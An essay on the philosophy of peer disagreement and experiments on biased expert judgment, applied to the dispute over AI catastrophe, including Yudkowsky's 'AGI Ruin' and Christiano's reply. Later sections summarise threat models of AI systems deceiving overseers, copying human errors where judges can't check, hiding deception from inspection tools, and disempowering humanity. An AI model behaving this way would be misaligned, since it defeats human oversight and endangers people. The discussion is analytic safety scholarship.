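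Elga therefore holds that you should trust your friend as much as you would have before either of you thought about the question. This does not always mean splitting the difference. If you already believed that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and would be the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% confident that you are right when one occurs. Elga treats answers that seem wildly wrong similarly. If you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that a friend whose answer struck you as insane was probably wrong. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has had to back down about half the time in such disputes, you should again give both answers equal weight.

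### When almost everything is in dispute

Elga argues that his view doesn't require you to give up every controversial opinion, even though someone you respect rejects each of them. In his example, Ann and Beth stand at opposite ends of politics and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it, and doesn't count her as a peer.

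One objection is that Ann only thinks Beth went wrong on the other questions because Ann disagrees with her about those too. If Ann treated all the questions as one big dispute, she would have no right to rate Beth as less reliable. Elga replies that Ann would then have no opinion of Beth's judgment left to consult. You can set aside what the tabloids say about a film star and still have an opinion of her, but you can't sensibly do the same with your belief that the earth exists, because too much of what you know depends on it. Ann's views on souls, pain and rights are similarly bound up with her ideas about who reasons well in ethics. Once she sets them all aside, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, so Elga's rule gives no verdict.

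Christensen doubts this, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, and this might be enough for some estimate of Beth's competence. He also thinks the pressure to change your mind should fade gradually as the area of dispute grows, whereas on Elga's account a neutral rating either exists or doesn't.

Christensen's own solution starts from a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. You can't refute him without using beliefs he disputes, so a rule that required you to move towards the view of anyone you couldn't independently show to be less reliable would make you take him seriously. Christensen instead proposes that you move towards someone's view to the extent that you have good independent reasons to think they are as well informed as you are and as likely to have reasoned well.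 You have plenty of such reasons for your friend at the restaurant and none for the man in the foil hat.

### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly thinks that Elga's view gives too little weight to the evidence people started with. Suppose two people study the same material, which in fact makes a hypothesis 20% likely. One of them says 20% and the other 80%. If they split the difference, they both arrive at 50%, even though one of them had read the material correctly. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but the two people say 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference takes them to 80% and appears to make that belief reasonable, although both misread the evidence.

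Kelly thinks that even the person who was right should take the other's disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another. Each checks it independently and mistakenly judges it unsound. Kelly says she should become less confident even after the first. The colleague's verdict is what he calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether she has judged the original evidence well. He thinks you should weigh both kinds, and that how much each counts varies from case to case. A proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's mistake doesn't cancel it. But when a great many people independently judge the same evidence, their opinions can count for nearly everything.

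Christensen has two replies. First, his rule says how to respond to one item of evidence, the other person's dissent, and someone who responds to it correctly may still be unreasonable because he mishandled everything else. Second, if the bill is $71.20, a half share with a 20% tip, rounded up, must be $43. If you relied fully on that reasoning, no friend's disagreement could ever matter. Kelly agrees that it does matter, so Christensen argues that you have to put your reasoning aside, at least partly, to take seriously the possibility that you made a mistake.

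*Independence* still has critics and defenders. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that something near Elga's position must be right. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples to Christensen's rule and endorses a revised version. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, it is still unsettled whether higher-order evidence should change your belief about the original question. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 that he is less confident of his position than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists shared it, but suspects he is still more confident than the position allows.

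### Demoting an opponent because of the disagreement

Other philosophers think that a disagreement can itself justify a lower opinion of the other person. Suppose you work out the bill on paper, check it, then redo it on a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says $45. Most people think you may stay confident and suspect that something odd has happened to her. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Christensen quotes, says that in a case like this his only basis for thinking less of his opponent is the disagreement itself.

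Jennifer Lackey (2010) generalises from such cases in *What should we do when we disagree?*, arguing that how far you must revise a belief depends on how well justified your confidence in it already was. When that confidence is very well justified, what she calls personal information can favour you. You know that you were paying attention, took no drugs and are not joking, and you can't be as sure of this about your friend.

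Christensen agrees with her about the careful calculation but denies that it refutes his rule. You could have reasoned the same way before you saw the bill: two people who both check this carefully almost never disagree, so if they do, one of them is confused or insincere, and you can rule that out better for yourself than for the other person. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43, but it works only because the method is so reliable. In mental arithmetic, an ordinary slip is the most likely explanation of a disagreement, and knowing that you are sober doesn't show that the slip wasn't yours.

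*Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2024) groups David Enoch's *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) with the defences of holding firm. Enoch argues that you can't treat yourself and an opponent as merely two truthometers, instruments with known rates of correct readings, because you have to use your own judgment to assess your own reliability. When you think an opponent has made a mistake, your reason is whatever persuaded you that your belief is true, not the fact that you hold it. He allows her apparent mistake to count as some reason to rate her lower. His subtitle recommends taking oneself seriously, "but not too seriously", so he does not think you can ignore her.

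Repeated disagreement can justify lowering your estimate of someone's reliability, even under Christensen's rule. In his example, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the remaining 1%, from a publisher called Acme, are 1% accurate. You have excellent reason to think yours is one of the accurate ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one point, you should become much less confident about that point. But if you then look up sixteen more facts and his almanac contradicts yours on all of them, you should conclude that he has an Acme and trust yours again, even on the first point.

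If every entry answers a yes-or-no question and the errors are independent, one contradiction lowers your confidence in your almanac's first entry from 98% to 60% and raises the probability that the stranger has an Acme from 1% to 20%. After a second contradiction, these figures are 93% and 86%, and after a third both exceed 99%. You now trust his almanac less without having assumed that any particular entry in yours is correct, but you did need a separate reason to trust your own, such as its publisher's reputation. *The Problem of Peer Demotion, Revisited and Resolved* (2021) similarly holds that disagreement is no evidence that you are the one who is right, though enough of it can undermine your belief that the two of you are equally reliable.

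### Discounts in the dispute about AI

Suppose an alarmed researcher wants to discount a dismissive colleague, or the other way round. Under Christensen's rule, he may use whatever he knows about her apart from the arguments in dispute, such as how much of the literature she has read. If he knows very little about her, he need not move far towards her view, but he also has no grounds for calling her incompetent. There is a lot of such evidence about people like Hinton and LeCun, who shared a prize for related work, and most of it suggests they are similarly competent. Under the rule, each would then have to move a good distance towards the other's view.

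Elga would also let the researcher use his colleague's record on neighbouring questions, such as whether AI systems tend to acquire subgoals that nobody gave them, or how quickly they will improve, as long as his own views on these questions don't simply follow from his view of catastrophe. He should hold the same mistakes against someone who accepts his conclusion, since that person may have reached it through premises he thinks are confused. If he and his colleague disagree about nearly everything relevant, he is in Ann's position on the whole set of questions. Elga's rule then doesn't require him to defer to her, but it doesn't imply that she is a poor judge either. Nielsen's disagreement with his acquaintance over cheap recipes for ending humanity is much narrower. If Nielsen counts the man as a peer on that question, Elga would have him give the man's view as much weight as his own.

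On Kelly's view, a researcher who has read the evidence correctly may stay closer to his original opinion than his colleague may to hers. But each will think that they are the one who read it correctly, and Kelly says that people can't be certain whether they have judged the evidence well. He also holds that other people's opinions should count for more when the evidence is weaker, and the evidence about AI catastrophe is much weaker than a mathematical proof if Nielsen is right that everyone is relying on toy models. However, those opinions should count for less to the extent that they depend on one another.

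Lackey's argument requires a belief as secure as your total for a bill you have checked twice, and no forecast about machines that don't yet exist is nearly that secure. The argument could apply to smaller points within the dispute. If someone multiplies six premises at 90% each and gives the conclusion 90% too, you may be confident that he made the mistake, whichever side he is on.

The almanac argument needs a long list of largely unrelated disagreements, but disagreements about AI are mostly related. Someone who expects slow progress will probably also expect engineers to have time to make corrections and governments to have time to react, so three disagreements may amount to one. The argument also assumes that hopeless sources are rare, like the one almanac in a hundred that came from Acme. When a large part of a field disagrees with you, it is hard to maintain that all those people are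 rare exceptions.

Enoch's position comes closest to allowing what the worked example did, which was to judge someone's competence by whether they agree with you, when your credence rests on your own reading of the arguments. But it lets you lower your estimate of someone's competence only if you are confident that they are wrong, and many alarmed people are not confident that a catastrophe will happen. Suppose your credence that it will happen is 0.10. If a researcher denies that it will, your estimate of her competence should rise from 0.70 to 0.78. You may still think that her credence of zero is foolish, but then you disagree about how much risk the evidence shows, and you would need to be confident of your answer to that question before lowering your estimate of her competence.

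The speaker also can't pass this kind of discount on to others. If he starts with 0.90 confidence in the claim, he may privately rate the dissenter at 0.55, provided that he lowers his own confidence to 0.79. A listener who starts at 0.50 has no reason to expect a competent person to affirm the claim, so the dissenter's denial should leave her rating of the dissenter at 0.70. If she has the same information about both people and hears them contradict each other, she should keep her confidence in the claim at 0.50 and lower both ratings to 0.64. The speaker can give her his arguments, but he can't ask her to start from his rating of 0.55, because it depends on a confidence in the claim that she doesn't have.

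## Experiments on how people judge who is an expert

Most people who dismiss a critic simply find her less impressive once they know what she thinks, without having a definition of understanding in mind or working out a rating for her. Psychologists have measured this reaction by showing people experts with the same qualifications but different opinions.

The best-known experiment is reported in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman wanted to know why the public disagrees so sharply about facts on which expert scientists largely agree. They sorted about 1,500 American adults by whether they favoured hierarchy and leaving individuals alone or equality and collective responsibility. Participants imagined that a friend was planning to read a book on climate change, the disposal of nuclear waste or laws that let people carry concealed handguns, and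 wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. They saw the author's CV, which listed a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The author was fictional, and the researchers chose at random which side his book took.

When the author wrote that climate change was an established danger, the hierarchical and individualistic participants were over 70 percentage points less likely than the egalitarian ones to call him an expert. When the same author wrote that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarian participants were over 50 points less likely to call him one. The other two topics showed the same pattern. Each group readily accepted the author as an expert when he took its side, so neither distrusted scientists in general.

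The researchers think people keep a biased tally of what experts believe, because they more readily count a scientist as an expert if he agrees with them. Each group then sincerely concludes that science is on its side. Suppose a woman who is alarmed about AI comes across a hundred AI researchers, fifty alarmed and fifty dismissive. If she takes nine in ten of the alarmed ones seriously and four in ten of the others, she will remember 45 alarmed experts and 20 dismissive ones. She can say in good faith that about 70% of the experts she knows of are alarmed, and that she respects plenty of people who disagree with her.

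Van der Linden (2017) criticises Kahan's wider theory in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, where he defends his own research against Kahan. The theory predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will only polarise people further, but van der Linden says that studies of how people respond to such statements have mostly not found this. His criticism concerns what happens when people hear about a whole field, so it doesn't undermine the finding about how they rate individual scientists. Both could be true, because it is easier to leave one professor out of one's own count of experts than to ignore a published count.

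### The Bayesian objection

The participants may have been reasoning well. If you are confident that the climate is warming dangerously, a scientist's denial gives you some reason to doubt him. In the previous section's example, the researcher's rating ended at 0.78 if she affirmed the claim and at 0.55 if she denied it. Two people equally confident of opposite views should therefore rate the same scientist 0.23 apart.

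This explanation could produce gaps as large as 50 and 70 points, because the gaps measure how many people called the author an expert, not how highly each person rated him. If everyone used the word "expert" for ratings above 0.60, everyone like the first person would call him an expert and nobody like the second person would. Their ratings would be only 23 points apart, but the gap would be 100 points. So we can't tell from the size of the gap how badly anyone reasoned.

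Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found a similar habit among scientists, who judged research reports to be better when the results agreed with what they already believed. He gave a Bayesian argument that the habit may be defensible, but also gave arguments against running science that way.

By the same arithmetic, anyone who lowers her rating of the scientist's expertise must also become less sure of her own view, but Kahan and colleagues recorded only how participants rated the scientist. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether a participant thought "he's probably wrong, but I'm less certain now" or "he's wrong, so he's no expert".

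### Credentials against opinions

A more recent experiment produced a result that is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian defence. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) first asked 208 Americans what matters in judging whether someone is an expert, and they gave little weight to the expert's politics. In a second study, 498 participants read short biographies that didn't mention the expert's opinions. Their trust rose for sensible reasons, chiefly long study of the topic, a relevant degree and recognition from other scientists.

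The researchers next included opinions in an experiment with 1,776 people, recruited to include similar numbers on each side of the abortion debate. Participants read a biography of someone who had written a best-selling book about abortion. In one version, the writer had studied medicine and had researched the topic ever since graduating. In the other, the writer was a mechanical engineer who had spent ten years at a consulting company and had taken up the topic only three years before the book. The biography described the writer as pro-choice or pro-life, or left out the writer's views. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

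When no views were given, the medical researcher's average trust rating was 4.92 and the engineer's was 3.98. A medical researcher who disagreed with the participant averaged 4.01, a drop of 0.91, which is about the same as the 0.94 gap between the two professions. An engineer who agreed with the participant averaged 5.05, about level with the medical researcher of unknown views. On a standard measure of effect size, opinions had more than twice the effect of credentials (0.195 against 0.075). The researchers found no sign that either camp was more biased.

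A Bayesian could accept all of that, but the author's opinions also changed how participants answered questions about the biography itself. When the author shared their view, participants thought the author had studied the topic for longer and had a more relevant academic background, though the biography described both. Whether a degree in mechanical engineering is relevant to abortion doesn't depend on what the engineer thinks about abortion. These effects were much smaller than the effect on trust. Güngör and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and then fill in the details to match, which lets them give a respectable reason for their preference.

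This makes it harder to discount a critic's view fairly based on how much she has read, because the experiment suggests that your estimate of her reading may already depend on her conclusion. A colleague who says that a dissenter "can't have read the arguments properly" may be reporting an honest impression, but he would need to check it against something else, such as what she can say about the arguments.

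Abortion is a hard case because it is partly a moral question, and you might reasonably want moral advice from someone who shares your values. The researchers also chose an extreme contrast in credentials and a topic on which most people already had opinions, and they think expertise might outweigh agreement where there has been no culture war. The study *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* supports this. In three samples of just over a hundred people each, participants read about a scientific claim and then about someone who disputed it. All three samples trusted the original scientist more when the person disputing the claim had no relevant expertise. The topics were deliberately non-partisan, so participants had little reason to care who was right. For most of the public, the debate about AI catastrophe probably falls between these cases, but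 it may be closer to abortion for people who have built a career or reputation on one side.

### Advice about meaningless shapes

Participants in these studies all judged experts on the question in dispute. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, instead tested whether agreement on one subject affects how people judge competence at another. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, learned to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer they saw what one of four other people had said, and on the shape questions they also learned who was right.

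The four others were really computer programs, and there was no rule for telling which shapes were blaps. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing. Participants then rated all four and, over 120 new shapes, repeatedly chose which of two to consult. They expected a bonus for doing well. The researchers ran the experiment twice; 97 people completed the first run and 101 the second.

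| Other person | Rated competence at shapes, out of 100 (first and second run) | Share of choices (first and second run) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on politics, 80% right | 75 and 72 | 33% and 33% |
| Agreed on politics, 50% right | 69 and 67 | 30% and 27% |
| Disagreed on politics, 80% right | 63 and 62 | 24% and 23% |
| Disagreed on politics, 50% right | 56 and 58 | 13% and 18% |

In both runs, participants rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate opponent. They also consulted the guesser more often, but that difference was statistically significant only in the first run. Marks and colleagues present this preference as a central finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the difference in ratings. When participants consulted the accurate opponent, they changed their answers about as often as when they consulted the guesser, or somewhat more often, so much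 of the harm came from their choice of whom to ask.

To reasonably favour political allies on the shape task, a participant would have to start with a very strong expectation that they are better at sorting shapes. Each of the four people whose records participants followed answered twenty shape questions during the learning stage, so the accurate opponent got about sixteen right and the like-minded guesser about ten. Scores of sixteen and ten are 4,096 times more probable if the opponent is the one who is right 80% of the time and the ally is guessing than if the reverse is true. Participants were following four records at once and surely remembered them imperfectly, which weakens the evidence, but imperfect memory alone would not favour allies. One limitation is that the researchers kept only participants who could correctly say which of the four were politically similar to them. This excluded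 more than a third of the people who finished the learning stage in the first run and nearly half in the second.

Marks and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged financial assets while watching someone else do the same. When the two agreed, participants raised their opinion of the other person even before learning how the asset had done, as a Bayesian would. But once they knew the result, they gave the other person considerable credit for correct judgments they had shared and hardly any for correct judgments they had rejected. Once you know the answer, your agreement is no longer evidence of whether the other person was right. If anything, the other person should get more credit for being right when you were wrong, because the question was probably hard. Participants may have attributed the other person's success to luck, but if so, they were less inclined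 to do this when they had made the same guess.

Someone who behaves like this can't correct a poor opinion of a critic by watching her record, because he doesn't count the successes that ought to change his mind. If a researcher who dismisses AI risk correctly predicts that a feared capability will arrive late, or an alarmed one correctly predicts that it will arrive early, the other side may barely notice.

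### How disagreement looks from the inside

Ross and Ward (1996), in *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, offer an explanation of why none of this feels like bias. They argue that people assume they see the world as it is, and so expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. When someone disagrees, it seems to them that she must lack the information, be too lazy or irrational to draw the right conclusion from it, or be biased by ideology or self-interest.

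On this view, "they do not understand the problem" is the charitable explanation, since it assumes that the critic would agree if someone explained things properly. If she turns out to know the arguments and still disagrees, the speaker turns to harsher explanations, such as irrationality and bias, and may start to talk about her agenda. These explanations leave out the possibility that she might have reasonably weighed the same information differently, or that the speaker might be wrong.

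Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested part of this account in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*. They asked supporters and opponents of abortion rights how they interpreted information relevant to the debate, and how they thought the other side would interpret it. They also asked liberals and conservatives the same questions about a racially charged killing in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. The two sides' interpretations differed, but by less than either side assumed. Participants also tended to think that ideology had influenced their own views less than other people's. Some of them may have been right, but most people can't be less influenced by ideology than most others.

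The study concerns how people picture their opponents, and doesn't show that the opponents were well informed. Some critics really don't know the arguments. But naive realism predicts that people will assume their critics are uninformed whether or not they are, so the fact that this explanation comes easily to mind is no reason to believe it.

### Specialists and the dispute about AI

No experiment published by October 2026 seems to have asked people to judge AI researchers with identical credentials who differ only in whether they accept the catastrophe claim. The closest recent work measures trust in AI scientists as a group. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general,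 mostly because they feared that AI research had dangerous unintended consequences. The survey doesn't show whether worried respondents would think better of an AI scientist who shared their worry.

Nearly all the participants described so far were also laypeople, whereas the people who accuse each other of not understanding AI risk are often specialists. Güngör and colleagues mention that specialists have the advantage of being able to use their own knowledge to recognise knowledge in others. A physicist, for example, can tell within minutes whether a stranger knows any physics. But this advantage shrinks when specialists disagree about the question being debated, because the knowledge each would use to judge the other includes their own answer to that question.

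Koehler's studies of scientists are the best evidence that training doesn't remove the bias. In one study, graduate students in the sciences favoured reports that agreed with them, and in another, so did practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over extrasensory perception. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of a method, than for narrow ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. If this also holds for judging expertise, a speaker should trust a very broad judgment like "She does not understand the problem" less than a specific complaint about something she said.

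Other evidence is more favourable to specialists. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave problems of legal interpretation to 253 sitting judges and to members of the public. On matters like climate change, the judges were as divided by their values as everyone else. But the judges' answers to the legal problems, unlike the public's, did not follow their values. Lawyers did as well as the judges, while law students did only a little better than the public.

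Judges interpret statutes every working day, using methods they share with colleagues who would object to a bad argument. An AI researcher's everyday work gives her the same kind of practice in judging whether a colleague can train a model or read a learning curve, so I expect her to judge those skills fairly well whatever the colleague thinks about catastrophe. Nobody gets that kind of everyday practice in forecasting the end of human control. Field found that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so some specialists may be more like the law students than the judges when they assess someone's expertise on this question. People who work on safety full time know those ideas much better, but they too have had no catastrophes, and few agreed near misses, to check their judgments of expertise against.

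## How people alarmed about AI have tied understanding to agreement

The participants in these experiments never had to say what would make them respect an expert who disagreed with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and originated many of the alarmed side's arguments, has come closer to writing this down than most people in the AI debate. His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, gives 43 numbered points about why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least human ability across most tasks, would kill everyone if people built it in anything like the current way. Most of the points are technical, and a reader can dispute them one at a time. A few are about other people, and in these he describes what someone must be able to do before he regards them as his equal.

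### What readers must already see

In point −3, the first of three preliminary points before the list proper, Yudkowsky assumes that readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are "and why they're true". Orthogonality is the thesis that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind. He tells anyone who doesn't know these ideas, or doesn't see for themselves why they are true, to find a different introduction. He adds that none of the major funders in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, seem to be "visibly in denial" about them.

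Writers have to assume some background, but Yudkowsky gives the same advice to a newcomer who has never met the terms and to a critic who knows them well and thinks one of the theses is false. An introduction would help the newcomer, but the critic may already have read several. She can't meet his condition however much she reads, because "see" works like "know", and you can only see why something is true if it is true. The phrase "in denial" also implies that what is being denied is true.

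This condition excludes fewer people than it may seem to, since someone can accept both the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and still reject the catastrophe claim. Orthogonality is only about which minds are possible. Instrumental convergence is about what a system with goals will tend to do, not whether engineers will build such systems or could correct them in time.

One commenter under the list disagreed most with point −3. They accepted some forms of the two theses but doubted that these would matter for the AIs people will actually build. They thought that a language model such as GPT-3 gets its power from compressing data and recognising patterns, and that designers can choose whether to add the pursuit of goals. This commenter clearly understood the terms. Another commenter responded to the argument itself, saying that an AI without any agency could not form useful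 concepts that humans have never thought of.

Yudkowsky makes a harsher but much fairer accusation in point −2. He says he would settle for a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that anybody who thinks he demands more of alignment has "failed at reading comprehension". This is fairer because readers can check it against the text, and a critic can correct her misreading and still think he is wrong. An admirer who misread him in the same way would deserve the same rebuke.

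### Who counts as a peer

In point 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that reading the document can't make anyone a core alignment researcher. That takes the ability to "spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which is "what makes somebody a peer of its author". In point 39, he says he worked these things out "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into them. He has little hope of getting real alignment work out of people who waited for someone else to persuade them, and he doesn't know how to teach the ability to "notice lethal difficulties" unaided. In point 42, he says that every existing plan for survival fails as soon as he points out the holes in it.

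The researcher in the invented conversation could have passed its test by changing her mind, but agreeing with Yudkowsky is not enough to pass his. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed at length in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), where he condensed the list into ten claims ending in doom. He fully accepted five of the first nine, mostly accepted three more, and agreed that the tenth followed from them. He answered one numbered point after another with "Yes, obviously". But he does not count as a peer under point 41, because he was responding to a document that someone else had written, and he says himself that he lacks technical knowledge of the field.

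Agreement is not sufficient, but it still seems to be necessary. Yudkowsky's document is a list of reasons why AGI will kill everyone, and nobody who thought most of the reasons mistaken would write it in earnest. The word "notice" also works like "see", since you can't notice a lethal difficulty that isn't lethal. If a researcher had thought of every item on the list by herself years ago, worked through each, and concluded that thirty of them had solutions, she would have shown as much independent thought as Yudkowsky, and arguably more. But she would have written a list of problems with their answers, and his wording leaves it unclear whether this would make her his peer or show that she had failed to notice thirty lethal difficulties.

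On the most generous reading she would be a peer, because point 41 is about an ability and not a belief. But nobody can demonstrate this ability any longer. Once Yudkowsky had published the list, anyone who wrote a similar one had been prompted by his. (Two weeks later he set other people a new writing challenge.)

He does grant that he can be wrong. "It's guaranteed that some of my analysis is mistaken," he writes, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction." This is reasonable for any single technical point, since a problem may turn out to be harder or easier than he thought. But it can't be true of the conclusion when the conclusion is nearly certain. Suppose someone is 99% sure of catastrophe and thinks there is a one in ten chance that his analysis contains a flaw that would bring him down to 50% if he found it. His credence should already be about 94%. A flaw in the other direction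 could raise the 99% by one point at most. So someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe and expects to find mistakes should expect them, on balance, to make him more hopeful.

In point 37, Yudkowsky compares optimists about AGI to young scientists who take on a hard problem full of confidence, ignore the field's cynical old veterans, and then discover for themselves how hard it is. With AGI, he says, the discovery would kill them, so they should "do the Bayesian thing" and adopt now the view they will predictably hold later. The principle is correct, but only someone who already believes the problem is very hard can predict that optimists will come to agree. An optimist who has thought about it expects to keep roughly her current view, and the story of the young scientists gives her no reason to expect otherwise.

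Several things count in Yudkowsky's favour. One commenter took his real complaint to be a shortage of original researchers, since nobody else was discovering new items for the list. He writes that he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. If "peer" means a person who could take over his work, it is fair to ask for originality. When another commenter objected that he was insulting people who might help and asking them to acknowledge that he was smarter, he answered that he had spent years being politer and that people had nodded along and carried on with their lives. He also doesn't say outright that everyone else's opinions about the risk are worthless. In point 43 he describes a civilisation that survives as one where people who raise a possible planetary danger meet with "either solution plans or a reason why that shouldn't happen", and a dissenter can supply such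 a reason.

But "peer" also suggests someone whose judgment you should take as seriously as your own, and readers may confuse the two meanings. In the epistemology of disagreement, you decide whether someone is your peer before you look at her answer, whereas under point 41 you can decide only by reading what she has written on the disputed question and checking that she wrote it before you did.

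Mowshowitz's summary goes further than the original. Its sixth claim is that only Yudkowsky seems able to understand the problems well enough to explain them, and that nobody who can't explain them can do useful safety work. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but doesn't think "we can be so confident there aren't valuable others out there". One review praises *AGI Ruin* as showing why AI safety is "superior to most other elite groups". Another reader reports avoiding other people's views on alignment after reading it, to form their own. If this reader ends up alarmed, their agreement will be independent of everyone's views except Yudkowsky's.

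### Whether nobody else had written it

As evidence for his low opinion of the field, Yudkowsky says that nobody else published such a list in the five years or so when he was too busy to do it. He considers the possibility that someone had the knowledge but couldn't write comprehensibly, and thinks it unlikely.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky's list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, that it mainly collects points people had already made, and that its selection reflects Yudkowsky's interests more than any objective order of importance. He adds that others had published more careful arguments about more important difficulties. His example is an ARC report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. He says it describes at least ten difficulties of the same type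 and severity as the list's twenty or so technical ones. About half of the report's difficulties are also in the list, and he considers the other half more important, if anything.

Some of the difficulties ARC describes build on one another. An AI trained to give answers that human judges rate as correct will learn to produce what the judges would say, including their mistakes, instead of the truth. Removing every mistake from the training examples may not solve this, because an AI that understands the world well already has a model of people and can use it to predict what a judge would say. It would give the right answers in training and then copy human errors in situations where the judges can't tell. Even an AI that starts without such a model may find it simpler to learn one than to learn to report honestly. ARC's report came out before Yudkowsky's list, so most of the researchers plainly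 didn't need the list to find reasons for alarm.

Evan Hubinger, who led a well-known 2019 paper on how AI systems could acquire goals of their own during training, replied in the comments. He matched items on the list to earlier publications and named five further difficulties off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for inspecting an AI could not show that it was safe unless you also knew how its developers had trained it, because a deceptive system could in principle hide its deception the way a cipher hides a message. Other commenters defended Yudkowsky. One thought that some of Hubinger's quotations made different points from the items they were matched to, and that the list was clearer and franker than anything before it.

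Another commenter, who admired Hubinger's paper, suspected that Yudkowsky would regard it as prompted by him, since the idea resembled one of his own. By that standard almost no one could pass the test, because nearly everyone who works on AI catastrophe has read Yudkowsky or learned from somebody who has. The same commenter thought that even Yudkowsky's claim to have started from nothing did not quite fit his autobiographical essays about how his thinking developed.

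The silence would be weak evidence even if nobody had published anything similar. Suppose you think it equally likely that others could or couldn't have written the list. Silence was certain if nobody could, but people who could might also have kept quiet because they had more urgent work or thought the points were already familiar. One commenter said that Christiano and MIRI's Nate Soares could have written it but believed they had better things to do. If there was an 80% chance that people able to write the list would stay silent, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, and the silence raises your credence that nobody else could have written it from 50% to 56%.

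Yudkowsky argues that there is no safe and easy way to prevent every other group from building a dangerous AGI, partly because nobody has ever proposed one. Mowshowitz reasons here in a similar way. He replies that he would not publish a workable way if he had thought of one, so he doesn't treat the lack of public proposals as strong evidence that no such way exists.

### Informed dissent among the alarmed

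*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* begins with about twenty points on which Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky, so a reader has less reason to suspect him of missing the point than if he dismissed the danger. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity for resistance. He also thinks there may be no consensus about the danger before it arrives, that much safety research avoids the key difficulties, and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision.

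Christiano then gives a longer list of disagreements, and in several he accepts one of Yudkowsky's premises but rejects a closely related one. Yudkowsky argues that engineers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone, because if they failed nobody would be left to try again. Christiano agrees, but says Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that engineers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments beforehand. He rejects that claim because researchers can already study small-scale versions of the failures they fear. He thinks having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, since nothing forces a company to solve it before pressing on, but has far less effect on how hard the science is.

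Another reader had privately listed their own disagreements with Yudkowsky when *AGI Ruin* came out, and later found that the list overlapped a good deal with Christiano's reply. Both included the complaint about the first critical try, and both doubted that an aligned AI would have to take some drastic action to stop everyone else. Because each wrote down their objections before comparing them, their agreement is better evidence than if one had repeated the other, though weaker than agreement between strangers, since they belong to the same small community.

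Christiano also doubts, in turn, that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, in which a person states an opponent's view so well that judges can't tell them from a believer. This test is a better criterion of understanding than the one in point 41, since a person can pass it without changing their mind. But Christiano reports no such test of Yudkowsky, so his doubt is only an opinion.

He is equally blunt about Yudkowsky's expertise, calling him unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". He says the story of the young scientists in point 37 doesn't rest on knowledge of the history of science or on research experience. He also counts two of Yudkowsky's forecasts against him: that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, a particle they later found, and that real AI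 would probably come from a small group and not a large industry. These are fair reasons to discount Yudkowsky's judgment, because an optimist could be just as ignorant about interpretability and anyone can look up a forecast. But they may be weak reasons, because an opponent selected the two forecasts, and people tend to give an opponent little credit for being right.

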